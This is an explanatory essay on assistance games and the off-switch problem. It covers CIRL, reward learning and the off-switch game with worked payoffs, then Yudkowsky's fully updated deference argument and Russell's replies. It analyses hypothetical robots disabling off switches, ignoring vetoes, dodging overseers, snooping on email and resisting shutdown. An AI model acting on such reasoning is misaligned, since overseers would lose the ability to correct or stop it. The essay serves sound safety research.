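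| What happens | Average with the initial probabilities | V |
|---|---|---|
| Paints blue without asking | 2 | 2 |
| Paints yellow without asking | −2 | −2 |
| Washes the walls without asking | 1 | 1 |
| Asks, hears "blue", paints blue | 1 | 9 |
| Asks, hears "yellow", paints yellow | −3 | 9 |
| Asks, hears "yellow", paints blue | 1 | −11 |

One could fairly object that the column for V is a fixed objective. If designers gave a robot those numbers as its complete objective, the robot would phone the owner and then use the colour the owner named. So a machine can know every number in its objective and still have a reason to ask, provided the numbers depend on what people say or do.

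The initial average gives blue walls the same value whatever the owner says, and so would any other three numbers the designers might have chosen for the three jobs. An AI maximising such numbers would have no reason to ask, because asking would only subtract 1 from the largest of them. V is also fixed and could be known, but the value it gives a job depends on what the owner says, so Russell's talk of a flow of information describes the difference better than his talk of fixed, known objectives.

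### The assistance game as a decision problem

The assistance game turns this dependence into a general model. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human and a robot with these parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the next state is s′ if the current state is s and the players take actions a_H and a_R
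- Θ, the set of possible values of a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward that both players receive at each step
- P₀(s, θ), the probability of each starting state and each value of θ
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

Both players see the state and each other's actions, but only the human sees θ. Each tries to maximise the expected total reward, discounted by γ.

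On the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that he and his colleagues wanted to add as little as possible to a Markov decision process, so they added a second player, the robot, and hid part of the reward from it. Because the reward belongs to the human, the robot isn't supposed to copy the human's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a robot that watches someone's morning routine. If it applied ordinary inverse reinforcement learning naively, it would wash its own face and then try to drink coffee. In their assistance game, it would make the coffee while the person is washing.

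Suppose the human follows a given rule, or *policy*, π(a_H | s, θ), which gives the probability of each action in each state for each value of θ. Shah explained on TalkRL that the game can then be turned into a problem for the robot alone, by treating θ as a part of the state that the robot can't see and the human's behaviour as part of how the world changes.

The full state is then the pair (s, θ), in which θ never changes. When the robot acts, π gives the probability of each human response, T gives the probability of each next state, and R gives the reward. This is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a planning problem in which the agent sees only part of the state.

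The robot keeps a probability b(θ) for each value of θ. After seeing the human take action a_H in state s, it revises them by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π(a_H | s, θ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At any single step, it can safely average the reward over θ using its current b, but it would go wrong if it planned several steps ahead as if b would stay the same. The painter with a phone does well because it plans for its probability of blue to change from 0.6 to either 1 or 0.

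In this POMDP, R is one unchanging function, so step 3 of the objection is correct about the assistance game too.

A fixed reward function with a hidden parameter is ordinary. A courier robot may know which employee it has to deliver a parcel to but not which floor she works on. Its goal is fixed and known, but it still has a reason to ask at reception. Machines built on the standard model could always ask questions like this. In an assistance game, the human's preferences are also a hidden fact, like the floor.

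This also complicates the claim in Russell's progress report that the new model is "strictly more general than the standard model". If Θ contains only one value, the robot has nothing to learn about the objective and the game reduces to the standard case, as Russell holds. But an assistance game with a given human policy also reduces to a POMDP, a kind of planning problem that long predates assistance games. Each model therefore contains the other, unless the standard model excludes rewards that depend on a hidden fact about a person. Russell's claim is best read as assuming that restriction.

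People behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them, so the human's policy can't be treated as fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best pair of policies for the human and the robot also reduces to a POMDP. The reduction introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. Because the coordinator doesn't know θ, it gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ, and it tells the robot what to do. The problem then has a single decision-maker and one hidden fact, θ. Under some of the best rules, the human does something less useful in itself because it teaches the robot more.

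### Learning first, or learning while acting

A machine can learn about preferences and still miss most of these benefits. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a LessWrong post, describes a naive plan that alignment researchers used to discuss. The plan was to collect a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, use inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward function from it, and train an AI to maximise that function. The post presents assistance games as a response to some of the problems with this plan.

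*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which Shah wrote with co-authors and discussed on TalkRL, compares two approaches. In *reward learning*, one module works out what the human wants and a separate module acts on the result. In *assistance*, a single module does both, so a plan can include finding something out later.

Shah's main example is a robot baking a pie for Alice. She is at the office, where the robot can't talk to her, and she might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three. An assisting robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and adds it. A reward-learning robot can't form that plan, because its second module can't choose to ask a question. It must either wait for her before starting or guess the filling.

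Passing on all the first module's probabilities instead of a single guess doesn't help. The second module will receive no further evidence, so by the averaging result it would behave the same way if it received only the average. Shah and his co-authors show that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game in which all the communication comes before any action. Once such a robot starts acting, its uncertainty no longer affects what it does.

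Separating the modules also leads to bad questions. Shah imagines a household robot that asks when its owner likes to have dinner, then what colour the owner would paint the house, and then where the owner would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All three questions bear on the owner's reward function, and a module that only learns that function can't distinguish the ones that will matter. An assisting robot can postpone the question about aliens until it has some reason to expect them. The paint question, which was worth up to 8 to the decorating robot, is worth nothing to a robot that will only ever cook.

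An assisting robot also doesn't always need to ask. In another of Shah's examples, the robot starts by loading dirty dishes into the dishwasher, then notices someone collecting ingredients for a pie and fetches a mixing bowl and an egg beater. A reward learner could watch a person bake a whole pie and help the next time, but it couldn't start helping halfway through.

People often suggested to Shah that the two modules could take turns, perhaps with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting. He and his co-authors included this design to show that it doesn't solve the problem, because the acting module still plans as if its latest estimate were final. If it has flour and a 40% guess that the person wants cherry pie, it has no reason to stop after making the crust and wait for the next round of questions.

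Some experimental evidence supports learning and acting at the same time. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) tested an assistant that advises a decision-maker whose reward function it doesn't know. With simulated decision-makers, it did significantly better than systems that first elicited a reward function and then took over the decisions. An assistant that also inferred the decision-maker's biases did better than one that ignored them. The first advantage may come partly from leaving the final choice to the decision-maker, and not only from learning while acting.

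Shah distinguishes how developers train a system from how the trained system behaves. Human feedback could in principle produce either a reward learner or an assistant, but how developers collect it still matters. Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare responses and the training favours responses like those they preferred. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) propose assistance games as an alternative in *AssistanceZero*. One reason they give is that training a system to produce highly rated single responses discourages it from asking clarifying questions. For example, if the painter's designers scored each step separately, phoning would earn −1 and painting the room blue would earn 2 on average, even though phoning is the first step of the best plan.

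Doing everything in one module takes a lot of computation, because an ideal assistant has to keep a probability for every reward function the human might have and update them all after everything the human does. Shah says that solving this POMDP exactly is computationally intractable. He asks whether the ideal assistant is what people should want, not how to build one. Hadfield-Menell said on the AXRP podcast that assistance games are primarily a tool for analysis. He thought that designing a system as the solution to one would not, by itself, meaningfully reduce the danger from very advanced AI, because the inference methods available at the time couldn't track the right kinds of uncertainty.

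Most progress since then has come from restricting the problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the human and the assistant interact over many rounds and the assistant observes only the human's actions. The paper measures success by *assistance regret*, the gap between the total utility the pair achieved and what the best joint policies in hindsight would have achieved.

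### When a machine has a reason to ask

An assistance game can correct the standard model's second fault, that the AI has no reason to ask, while keeping the objective fixed. The painter with a phone gets its reason to call from V, as the sandwich drone did.

An uncertain painting robot has reason to ask only if it can get an answer reliable enough to change what it does, and if the benefit of asking outweighs the drawbacks. That benefit falls to zero as the robot approaches certainty. A designer can therefore build a very uncertain machine that asks no questions, either because it learns and acts in separate phases or because it gives too much weight to avoiding interruptions.

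The painting robot benefits from the information, whatever its source. Suppose it could find out the colour by reading the owner's email, with a penalty of 0.5. That plan would be worth 9.5, so the robot would read the email instead of calling, unless its candidate utility functions included the owner's dislike of snooping. The robot therefore has a reason to learn what the owner wants, which is weaker than a reason to let the owner decide.

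## Why an uncertain machine lets itself be switched off

Letting someone decide means accepting their decision as well as hearing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small game between a human and a robot with an off switch to study when a machine would do this.

Suppose a gardening robot is considering cutting down an old apple tree that shades its owner's vegetables. It has three options. It can cut down the tree without giving the owner a chance to intervene, for instance by first disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell the owner its plan and wait for the owner to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

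Let U be the owner's utility from felling the tree, with 0 for leaving it alone. The owner knows U. The robot tries to maximise the owner's utility but doesn't know U. Its prior gives a 60% chance that the owner would rather have the light, in which case U is 10, and a 40% chance that the owner is fond of the tree, in which case U is −12. In this game, a *rational* human is one who allows the act when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise.

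| Robot's move | Owner wants the tree gone (0.6) | Owner is fond of the tree (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fells the tree | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes felling and waits | 10 | 0 | 6 |

In each column, waiting does as well as the better of the other two moves. The proof that this holds for any prior is short. With a rational owner, waiting yields U when U is at least 0, and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0). That is never less than U and never less than 0, so if E means expected value:

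E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. The gap between them is the smaller of the expected harm that the owner's veto prevents, here 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, and the expected benefit that the owner's permission allows, here 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the robot thinks the act could be good or bad, both amounts are above zero, so deferring is strictly better. Even for a robot that is 99% sure the owner wants the tree gone, felling it straight away is worth 9.78 and deferring is worth 9.9.

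If the designers replace the robot's uncertainty with its average and tell it that felling the tree is worth exactly 1.2, it can no longer learn anything about that value from a veto. If it expects a veto 40% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, so it does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a veto to lightning. If something stops a robot at random, the expected value of waiting is a weighted average of the value of acting and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two. The uncertain robot leaves its switch alone because it expects the owner to press it when U is negative.

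The uncertain robot always aims to maximise the owner's utility. This fixed objective gives it a reason to accept a veto, contrary to premise 4 of the circularity objection. As with Dewey's value learner, that reason doesn't extend to a change in the criterion itself.

### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the theorem and what it assumes. An agent has to choose from a list of acts, and before choosing it can find out which of several pieces of evidence, E₁, E₂ and so on, is true. Then:

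P(E₁) × (best expected utility given E₁) + P(E₂) × (best expected utility given E₂) + … ≥ best expected utility now

The reason is the same as for the painting robot's phone call. Whatever the evidence shows, the agent can still choose the act that looks best now. The phone call was the special case in which the answer removes all uncertainty, but Good's theorem also covers evidence that only shifts the probabilities.

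The theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It also requires that learning uses up nothing the agent values and does not change its utilities or options.

In the off-switch game, the evidence is the owner's reply. After hearing a rational owner's reply, a robot free to choose would fell the tree if the owner said "go ahead" and stop if the owner said "stop". Deferring to a rational owner leads to the same results, so it is worth exactly as much as learning the reply and then choosing.

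### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e, or 6 − 10.8e. This is more than the 1.2 from felling the tree at once when e is below about 0.44, so a robot this unsure would defer even to a rather unreliable owner.

A more confident robot tolerates much less error from its owner. If it is 90% sure that the owner wants the tree gone, it defers only while e is below about 0.12. At 99% the limit is about 0.012, and at 99.9% about 0.0012. A completely certain robot neither gains nor loses by deferring to a rational owner, but it won't defer to one who might make a mistake.

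Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a kinder model of human error, in which people rarely go wrong when a lot is at stake. The human allows the act with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). When β is close to 0 the human is almost perfectly rational, and when it is very large the human might as well toss a coin. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the robot's best move on its own is:

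σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how quickly the human's probability of allowing the act rises as U rises. A correction is a human decision that overrides what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if they came at random. The robot therefore has most reason to defer when it is very unsure of U and the human's decisions follow U closely.

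Sometimes a machine should refuse to be switched off. For example, if a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has good information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler has very little.

Both models of error are special cases. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief about U and any pattern of mistakes, and find that five numbers settle what the robot should do. Two are the average values of the act when it is good and when it is bad, and a third is the probability that it is good. The other two are the probabilities that the human allows a good act, r₁, and stops a bad one, r₂. Deferring is worth:

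P(good) × r₁ × (average value if good) + P(bad) × (1 − r₂) × (average value if bad)

Separating r₁ from r₂ makes a large difference. Consider an anxious owner who never permits an unwanted felling but vetoes some fellings they would have liked. The robot that is 60% sure will defer to this owner unless the owner vetoes at least 80% of the good fellings, while the robot that is 99% sure will stop deferring at about 1.2%. An easy-going owner never vetoes a good felling but lets many bad ones through. Even the robot that is 99% sure should defer to this owner, because any veto it receives will be correct. A confident robot is therefore reluctant to defer because it expects some vetoes to be mistaken, and those are the vetoes people would most want it to obey if its confidence were misplaced.

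These models assume that the robot starts out uncertain. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) instead have it learn from a person's choices, such as which of two risottos the person prefers when the amount of butter varies. They ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot saw 30 comparisons, some of them wrong, and then had to act, do nothing or defer. One version kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, and it never deferred. Versions that kept a probability distribution did defer, and how precisely they computed it made little difference.

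Benavoli and colleagues also consider communication that carries a penalty. In the tree example, a robot that is 60% sure would accept a penalty of up to 4.8 to consult a rational owner, but one that is 99% sure would accept only 0.12. A robot that is completely certain would never defer, even to a perfectly rational human, because any penalty breaks the tie between deferring and deciding for itself. They conclude that people who value the off switch should not attach a penalty to sending messages to the robot.

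Making the robot as uncertain as possible would not solve all this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a designer who chooses how uncertain to make a robot that will serve an unknown customer. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, because it became worse at choosing which act to propose. The loss grew with the number of acts it could choose from.

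### Following orders over time

A single veto gives the robot little chance to learn from the human's mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the human instead gives an order in every round, and the robot can follow it or do something else. The human values each action by a weighted sum of its features, and the robot infers the weights from the orders.

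Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot follows every order if and only if the human is rational. If the human sometimes errs, a robot that combines evidence from many orders can serve them better than an obedient one, but only by sometimes disobeying. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when the order was the best choice. When the human was more erratic, the robot learned more slowly but eventually gained more from its autonomy.

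That is a good argument for disobedience if the robot's model is right. When Milli and colleagues left some features the human cared about out of the model, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features was much safer, because the robot obeyed more and still learned what the human wanted.

They also tested a precaution in which the robot follows the first ten orders regardless, then checks how many it would have chosen to follow if each had been the first order it ever received. With their inference method, it should have chosen to follow nearly all ten. A low count suggests that the robot's model is missing something, so the robot stays obedient. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that for now designers should err on the side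 of obedience.

### Hearing a veto and ignoring it

Neth uses an example with an unreliable human to show that a robot can learn from a person's answer without deferring to it. Suppose the robot is 99% sure its owner wants the tree gone, and the owner gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. Deferring has an expected utility of about 9.70, slightly less than the 9.78 from felling the tree at once. If the robot asks anyway and the owner says "stop", Bayes' rule still gives a 67% chance that the owner wants the tree gone and has answered wrongly. Felling it then has an expected utility of about +2.7, so a robot that had only promised to listen would go ahead.

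Neth's example is an assistant called Rob, who may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. Once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. At 2%, hearing her answer but leaving the choice to Rob is still worth 40, because Rob would book whatever she said.

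Good's theorem assumes that learning leaves the agent's options unchanged, so it doesn't apply to a robot that defers. Such a robot gives up the option of hearing "stop" and carrying on, which is valuable if it is confident in its own judgement and expects the human to make mistakes.

Answers can be misleading for many reasons. A microphone may garble a reply, and people sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves. Neth points out that a robot designed to assume people never lie like this would be bad at any task that requires understanding people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

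Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore a veto that is probably a mistake, provided Rob's prior is reasonable. But designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right objective, and the right prior may be just as hard to write down.

Neth also argues that a single failure to defer could be disastrous if it were irreversible, borrowing Russell's example of a plan that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange. But a robot that recognises a small chance of catastrophe has a strong reason to ask first. If the possible loss from felling the tree were 1,200 instead of 12, the robot that is 99% sure would defer to an owner who was wrong up to 45% of the time. The sky example is worrying only if the robot badly underestimates how much people would mind, or how likely they are to mind.

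Neth's other objections concern the agent's own reasoning. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, as many people do, may turn down free information because the evidence might mislead it. Even an agent that maximises expected utility may turn it down if it isn't certain that it will update correctly. Exact updating by Bayes' rule is so demanding that real machines will have to approximate it, and Neth argues that if there is any chance of a faulty update, however small, it is rational to refuse free information in some situation. The machine therefore can't be guaranteed to always defer. The argument is weaker evidence about how often a real machine would refuse to defer, since such situations might be rare.

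### When the machine knows things the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the human perfectly rational and consultation free. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant has obtained some code and can see whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The person can't see this. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

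| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person learns nothing about the code from its waiting. The person's best policy is then to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The person then knows that a request for permission means modern code, and allows it on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to 7/4, the highest the pair can achieve. The assistant therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it shares the person's goal exactly and the person never makes a mistake.

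Garber and colleagues prove that when the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss. At the other extreme, an assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer.

Between those extremes, the assistant can defer less when the person knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When the person can see the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking. The extra information lets the pair avoid the worst outcome and run the code in every other case, but only if the assistant asks solely about the risky type of code.

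Letting the assistant send messages can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one more message turns an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, since the human then knows at least as much as the assistant does.

These policies maximise the human's payoff, so it isn't obvious that anyone should object to them. Garber and colleagues answer that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about, so an assistant that bypasses the switch to maximise it may be doing harm. That seems right, but the problem is then the first fault, pursuing a wrong objective, rather than the incentive to defer.

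*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds penalties for asking and for overseeing. In its version of the off-switch problem, if the AI asks about every proposal, the human learns nothing from a request about whether the proposal is good. The human must then either allow every proposal, in which case the AI is penalised for asking with no benefit, or shut down a good proposal along with the bad one. As with the file-deleting assistant, requests are more useful to the human if the AI doesn't always make them.

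### Two machines and one human

Adding a second machine weakens the link between a reliable human and a deferential machine. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) model two machines that can each take one of two acts or ask the human to choose. They count the pair as corrigible if the game's only equilibrium has both machines asking. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would do better by changing only its own strategy.

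One case could describe two industrial robots that have to process one of two resources and don't know which allocation the human prefers. Whatever the human prefers, each robot has a best action that doesn't depend on what the other does. Whether both robots ask the human depends on their beliefs and on how reliable the human is.

In another case, the robots don't know whether they are in a situation like that or in one that resembles rock-paper-scissors, where the best move for each depends on the other's. Dable-Heath and colleagues found regions in which a robot became more willing to ask as the human became less rational, which a designer who had studied only the single-robot game would not have expected. They computed these results for particular payoffs and assumed that the human follows a fixed rule, so it is hard to say how common the effect would be.

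### Expecting the human to know better

A machine that is certain of what people want may still have a reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that a robot could know the human's utility function exactly and still lack some vital fact about the world. Suppose the gardening robot is sure that its owner would like more light, but only the owner knows whether an electric cable runs through the tree's roots. If there is a 40% chance of a cable and hitting it would mean a loss of 12, the payoffs are the same as before, so the robot still waits.

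Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes a similar point in reverse by considering an agent that is certain of both its objective and its ability to carry it out. A human veto can only threaten this agent's plans. If its goal is human welfare, it has good reason not to kill the people who hold the veto, but it still gains by making them less likely to use it. Clark agrees that the incentive is reversed for an agent that is uncertain about its objective, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational.

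This makes uncertainty about preferences less special than Russell's argument suggests. The robot needs to expect that the human's decision will reflect something it doesn't know that is relevant to its own objective. This is why Russell also needs his first principle. A robot whose only goal was to clear trees would have no more reason to obey "stop" than the machine with the envelope had to listen to King Midas's pleas.

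The off-switch game therefore supports Russell against the claim that every fixed objective leads a machine to resist correction. But it doesn't guarantee that the machine will keep accepting correction, because a robot that keeps learning may come to trust its own estimate more than the owner's answer. Each time the owner decides whether to keep or cut down a tree, the gardening robot becomes surer about the next one, while the owner keeps making mistakes at the same rate.

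## What happens when the machine has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this growing confidence defeats the idea of using uncertainty to make machines defer. He set out the argument in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website for technical explanations. A machine has a reason to defer as long as people know something about its goal that it doesn't. But that also gives it a reason to find out what they know, and once it has *fully updated* on the evidence, it can pursue the goal without them. Yudkowsky argues that a machine that expects this may refuse to let people switch it off even while it is still unsure what they want.

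### Five policies and a sixth

Yudkowsky's machine starts with three candidate utility functions, each with a probability of one third, and no outcome scores highly on all three. For example, a gardening robot might have an empty plot whose owner wants vegetables, wild flowers or a lawn. The robot starts digging vegetable beds, then sees the owner running for the off switch. It concludes that the owner doesn't want vegetables, which leaves wild flowers and a lawn with a probability of one half each.

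Suppose the best garden the robot could make for this owner scores 1, and a garden with only half of it right scores 0.5. The owner, working alone, would plant the right thing but less well, and would score 0.6. If the robot first found out what the owner wanted and then planted it, the delay would reduce the score to 0.95.

| Policy | Owner wants flowers | Owner wants a lawn | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
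| Carry on with vegetables | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to flowers | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switch to a lawn | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Plant half of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shut down and leave the garden to the owner | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stay on, find out, then plant | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the robot had only the first five policies, it would let the owner switch it off. It only needs to believe that the owner would do better than its own best compromise. It can believe this even if it thinks the owner is a much worse gardener, because the owner would at least plant the right garden.

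A longer list of possibilities makes it easier to believe that the owner would do better than the compromise. If ten kinds of garden were still possible, a plot split ten ways would score 0.1, and the owner would only have to beat that. With a short list, the compromise can score higher than the owner's choice. Yudkowsky imagines a machine with only two candidate goals, paperclips and staples. By its standards, a universe filled with half of each would probably be better than anything people would do after switching it off.

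Staying on to learn beats all the other policies in the table. The robot dodges the owner, works out what they want planted, perhaps by asking, and plants it. In the off-switch game devised by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot could learn the owner's wishes only by letting the owner decide, but they end their paper by warning that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, consult those sources and then choose for itself.

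One reader of Yudkowsky's article objected that people who switch a machine off don't usually go back to working by hand. They would probably have help from another AI, perhaps a repaired version of the same one. If the repaired robot would reach 0.97, shutting down becomes the best of the six policies. The objection seems right when the owner wants to fix the robot's digging. It helps much less when the owner wants to change the robot's goal, because the current robot would judge its successor's garden by the current standard.

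### Resisting before the learning is done

The last row of the table has the same score in both columns. The robot can therefore know that staying on is the best policy without knowing which garden the owner wants, so from the start it has a reason to protect its switch.

Yudkowsky argues that if people can predict that a machine will want to run things by itself once it has seen all the evidence, a sufficiently intelligent machine can predict this too. An agent that follows Bayes' rule can't expect its beliefs to move in a direction it already knows, so it should behave as though it had already updated. He concludes that such a machine will be exactly as corrigible as one whose designers gave it the final utility function from the start.

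This goes a little too far. The gardening robot doesn't know which utility function it will end up with, and until it does, it asks questions that a robot with a known objective would never ask. It also stopped digging vegetable beds when the owner ran for the switch, so the owner did correct its behaviour. The two robots do share the same attitude to being switched off, and that is enough for Yudkowsky's argument.

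Some uncertainty may remain after the machine has learned all it can. Suppose the robot ends up thinking there is an 80% chance that the person wants flowers and a 20% chance that they want a lawn, and no further evidence can settle it. The averaging result for irreducible uncertainty then applies, so the robot acts as if it knew that flowers were worth 0.8 and a lawn 0.2. This average is its *fully updated utility*, which Yudkowsky calls T. The remaining doubt gives the robot no more reason to defer than a known objective would.

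Yudkowsky considers whether designers could block the sixth policy by making the machine believe that it can't learn which candidate is right, and finds that this would also remove its reason to defer. The robot lets the owner take over because it expects them to plant flowers if they want flowers and a lawn if they want a lawn. But if the owner's behaviour depends on what they want in this way, the robot can learn what they want by watching. If the owner would do the same thing in either case, and it were fairly good in both, the robot could probably do something similar itself and do it better.

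### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

In October 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander explained the argument to a wider audience in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, on Astral Codex Ten, and published replies from both men. CHAI is Russell's centre in Berkeley. Alexander's example is an AI that has somehow concluded that people want the universe tiled with paperclips in their favourite colour, which it thinks is probably blue. When its makers try to switch it off, they point out that it might get the colour wrong. It asks them their favourite colour, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

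Like the machine with King Midas's envelope, this AI asked a sensible question and acted on the answer, but it was never uncertain about its goal of making paperclips.

Russell answered that the example is circular. The AI could be sure that people want paperclips only if its designers had given every other possibility a prior probability of zero, which no sensible designer would do. With a sound prior, the AI starts out unsure what people want and gradually learns it. While it has more to learn, it acts cautiously and asks permission.

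Russell also argued that the sixth policy, "do nothing, keep observing", is an ordinary act, so the off-switch theorem applies to it. Observing might use scarce resources, or the AI might be blocking a train track. If the AI isn't certain that people will allow its plan, it does best to announce the plan and let them decide. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he asked, "what's the issue?"

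We can test this with the gardening robot. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that staying on would do serious harm, which would score 0, and that the owner would know. Staying on without permission is then worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Asking first is worth 0.855 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.915 if the owner is right every time, so the robot asks. It still asks if the owner sometimes forbids harmless observation, as long as this happens less than about 19% of the time.

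In the original table, however, staying on scores 0.95 whichever garden the owner wants. If the owner would forbid staying on with probability q, asking is worth 0.95 − 0.35q, so any chance of a refusal makes it better not to ask. Russell could reply, correctly, that an owner running for the switch is strong evidence that staying on is harmful. But the robot can use that evidence only if at least one of its hypotheses allows staying on to be harmful, so his answer about observation depends on his answer about the prior.

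Yudkowsky replied that an AI doesn't have to be certain before it stops exploring. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence worth collecting, as the painting robot did when it stopped phoning at 95% confidence. The AI can also foresee the point at which it will stop and defend itself until then. He worries that, for any learning rule anyone knows how to state, the average utility function at that point will be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

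A LessWrong post, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, describes the same limit in terms of information. It proposes that a Bayesian agent's caution comes from how much the agent still expects to learn, measured by how far it expects its later probabilities to differ from its present ones. For the painter, who gives blue a probability of 0.6 and has a truthful owner on the phone, the expected gain is about 0.97 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An agent can remove a given doubt only once, and the post cites a theorem that the expected gain falls to zero fairly quickly as the agent acts.

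Russell also considered a prior that excludes the true utility function but includes one very close to it. He argued that if an AI maximising the substitute gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, that would probably still be far better than anything they could achieve unaided. Alexander had written that the argument against deference applies even to a utility function that is only 0.1% different from the true one. Both can be right, because Russell's 0.1% is a loss in the result, not a difference between utility functions. A utility function could leave out just one of a thousand things that people value, and a powerful machine might sacrifice that thing completely for small gains in the rest. If it were breathable air, the loss would be far more than 0.1%.

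Alexander didn't feel able to judge between them, but he thought the answer depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that couldn't be corrected. He thought Russell's position made sense if it couldn't, and Yudkowsky's if it could. One of Russell's doctoral students reported an informal survey of graduate students at Russell's own centre, in which about two-thirds agreed more with Yudkowsky.

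### How a machine could stay wrong

The simplest way for the machine to finish learning and still be wrong is for its prior to give the truth a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. If Spizzirri is right that people don't have utility functions, every assistance game has this fault.

Such a machine may show no sign that anything is wrong, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidate theories it has. Suppose two remain, equally likely at first, and the owner then does something that had a probability of one in a billion under the first and two in a billion under the second. The machine ends up giving them probabilities of one third and two thirds. It could have reached the same mild preference between two reasonable theories, but both of these are absurd.

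One defender of the uncertainty approach argues that if people give an AI about 30 bits of evidence that they want to shut it down, meaning that they do something it had given a one-in-a-billion chance, it ought to suspect that the true hypothesis is missing and start looking for new ones. He thinks people would run out of influence over such an AI only if they kept making unreasonable demands. The idea is attractive, and similar in spirit to the check that Milli and colleagues ran on a robot's first ten orders. But designers would have to build it in, because an AI that only updates the probabilities of a fixed list of hypotheses won't look for new ones.

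The check could also fail if the AI has an easier explanation. Suppose it expects people to press the switch by mistake 2% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the odds against six in a row are more than ten billion to one, and the AI should start to doubt itself. But if it thinks people have one lasting misconception, the sixth press adds hardly any evidence to the first.

A machine can also stay wrong even when its prior includes the truth. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the robot is considering two shapes the person might want. The shape the person really wants needs the next block at the side. The other needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

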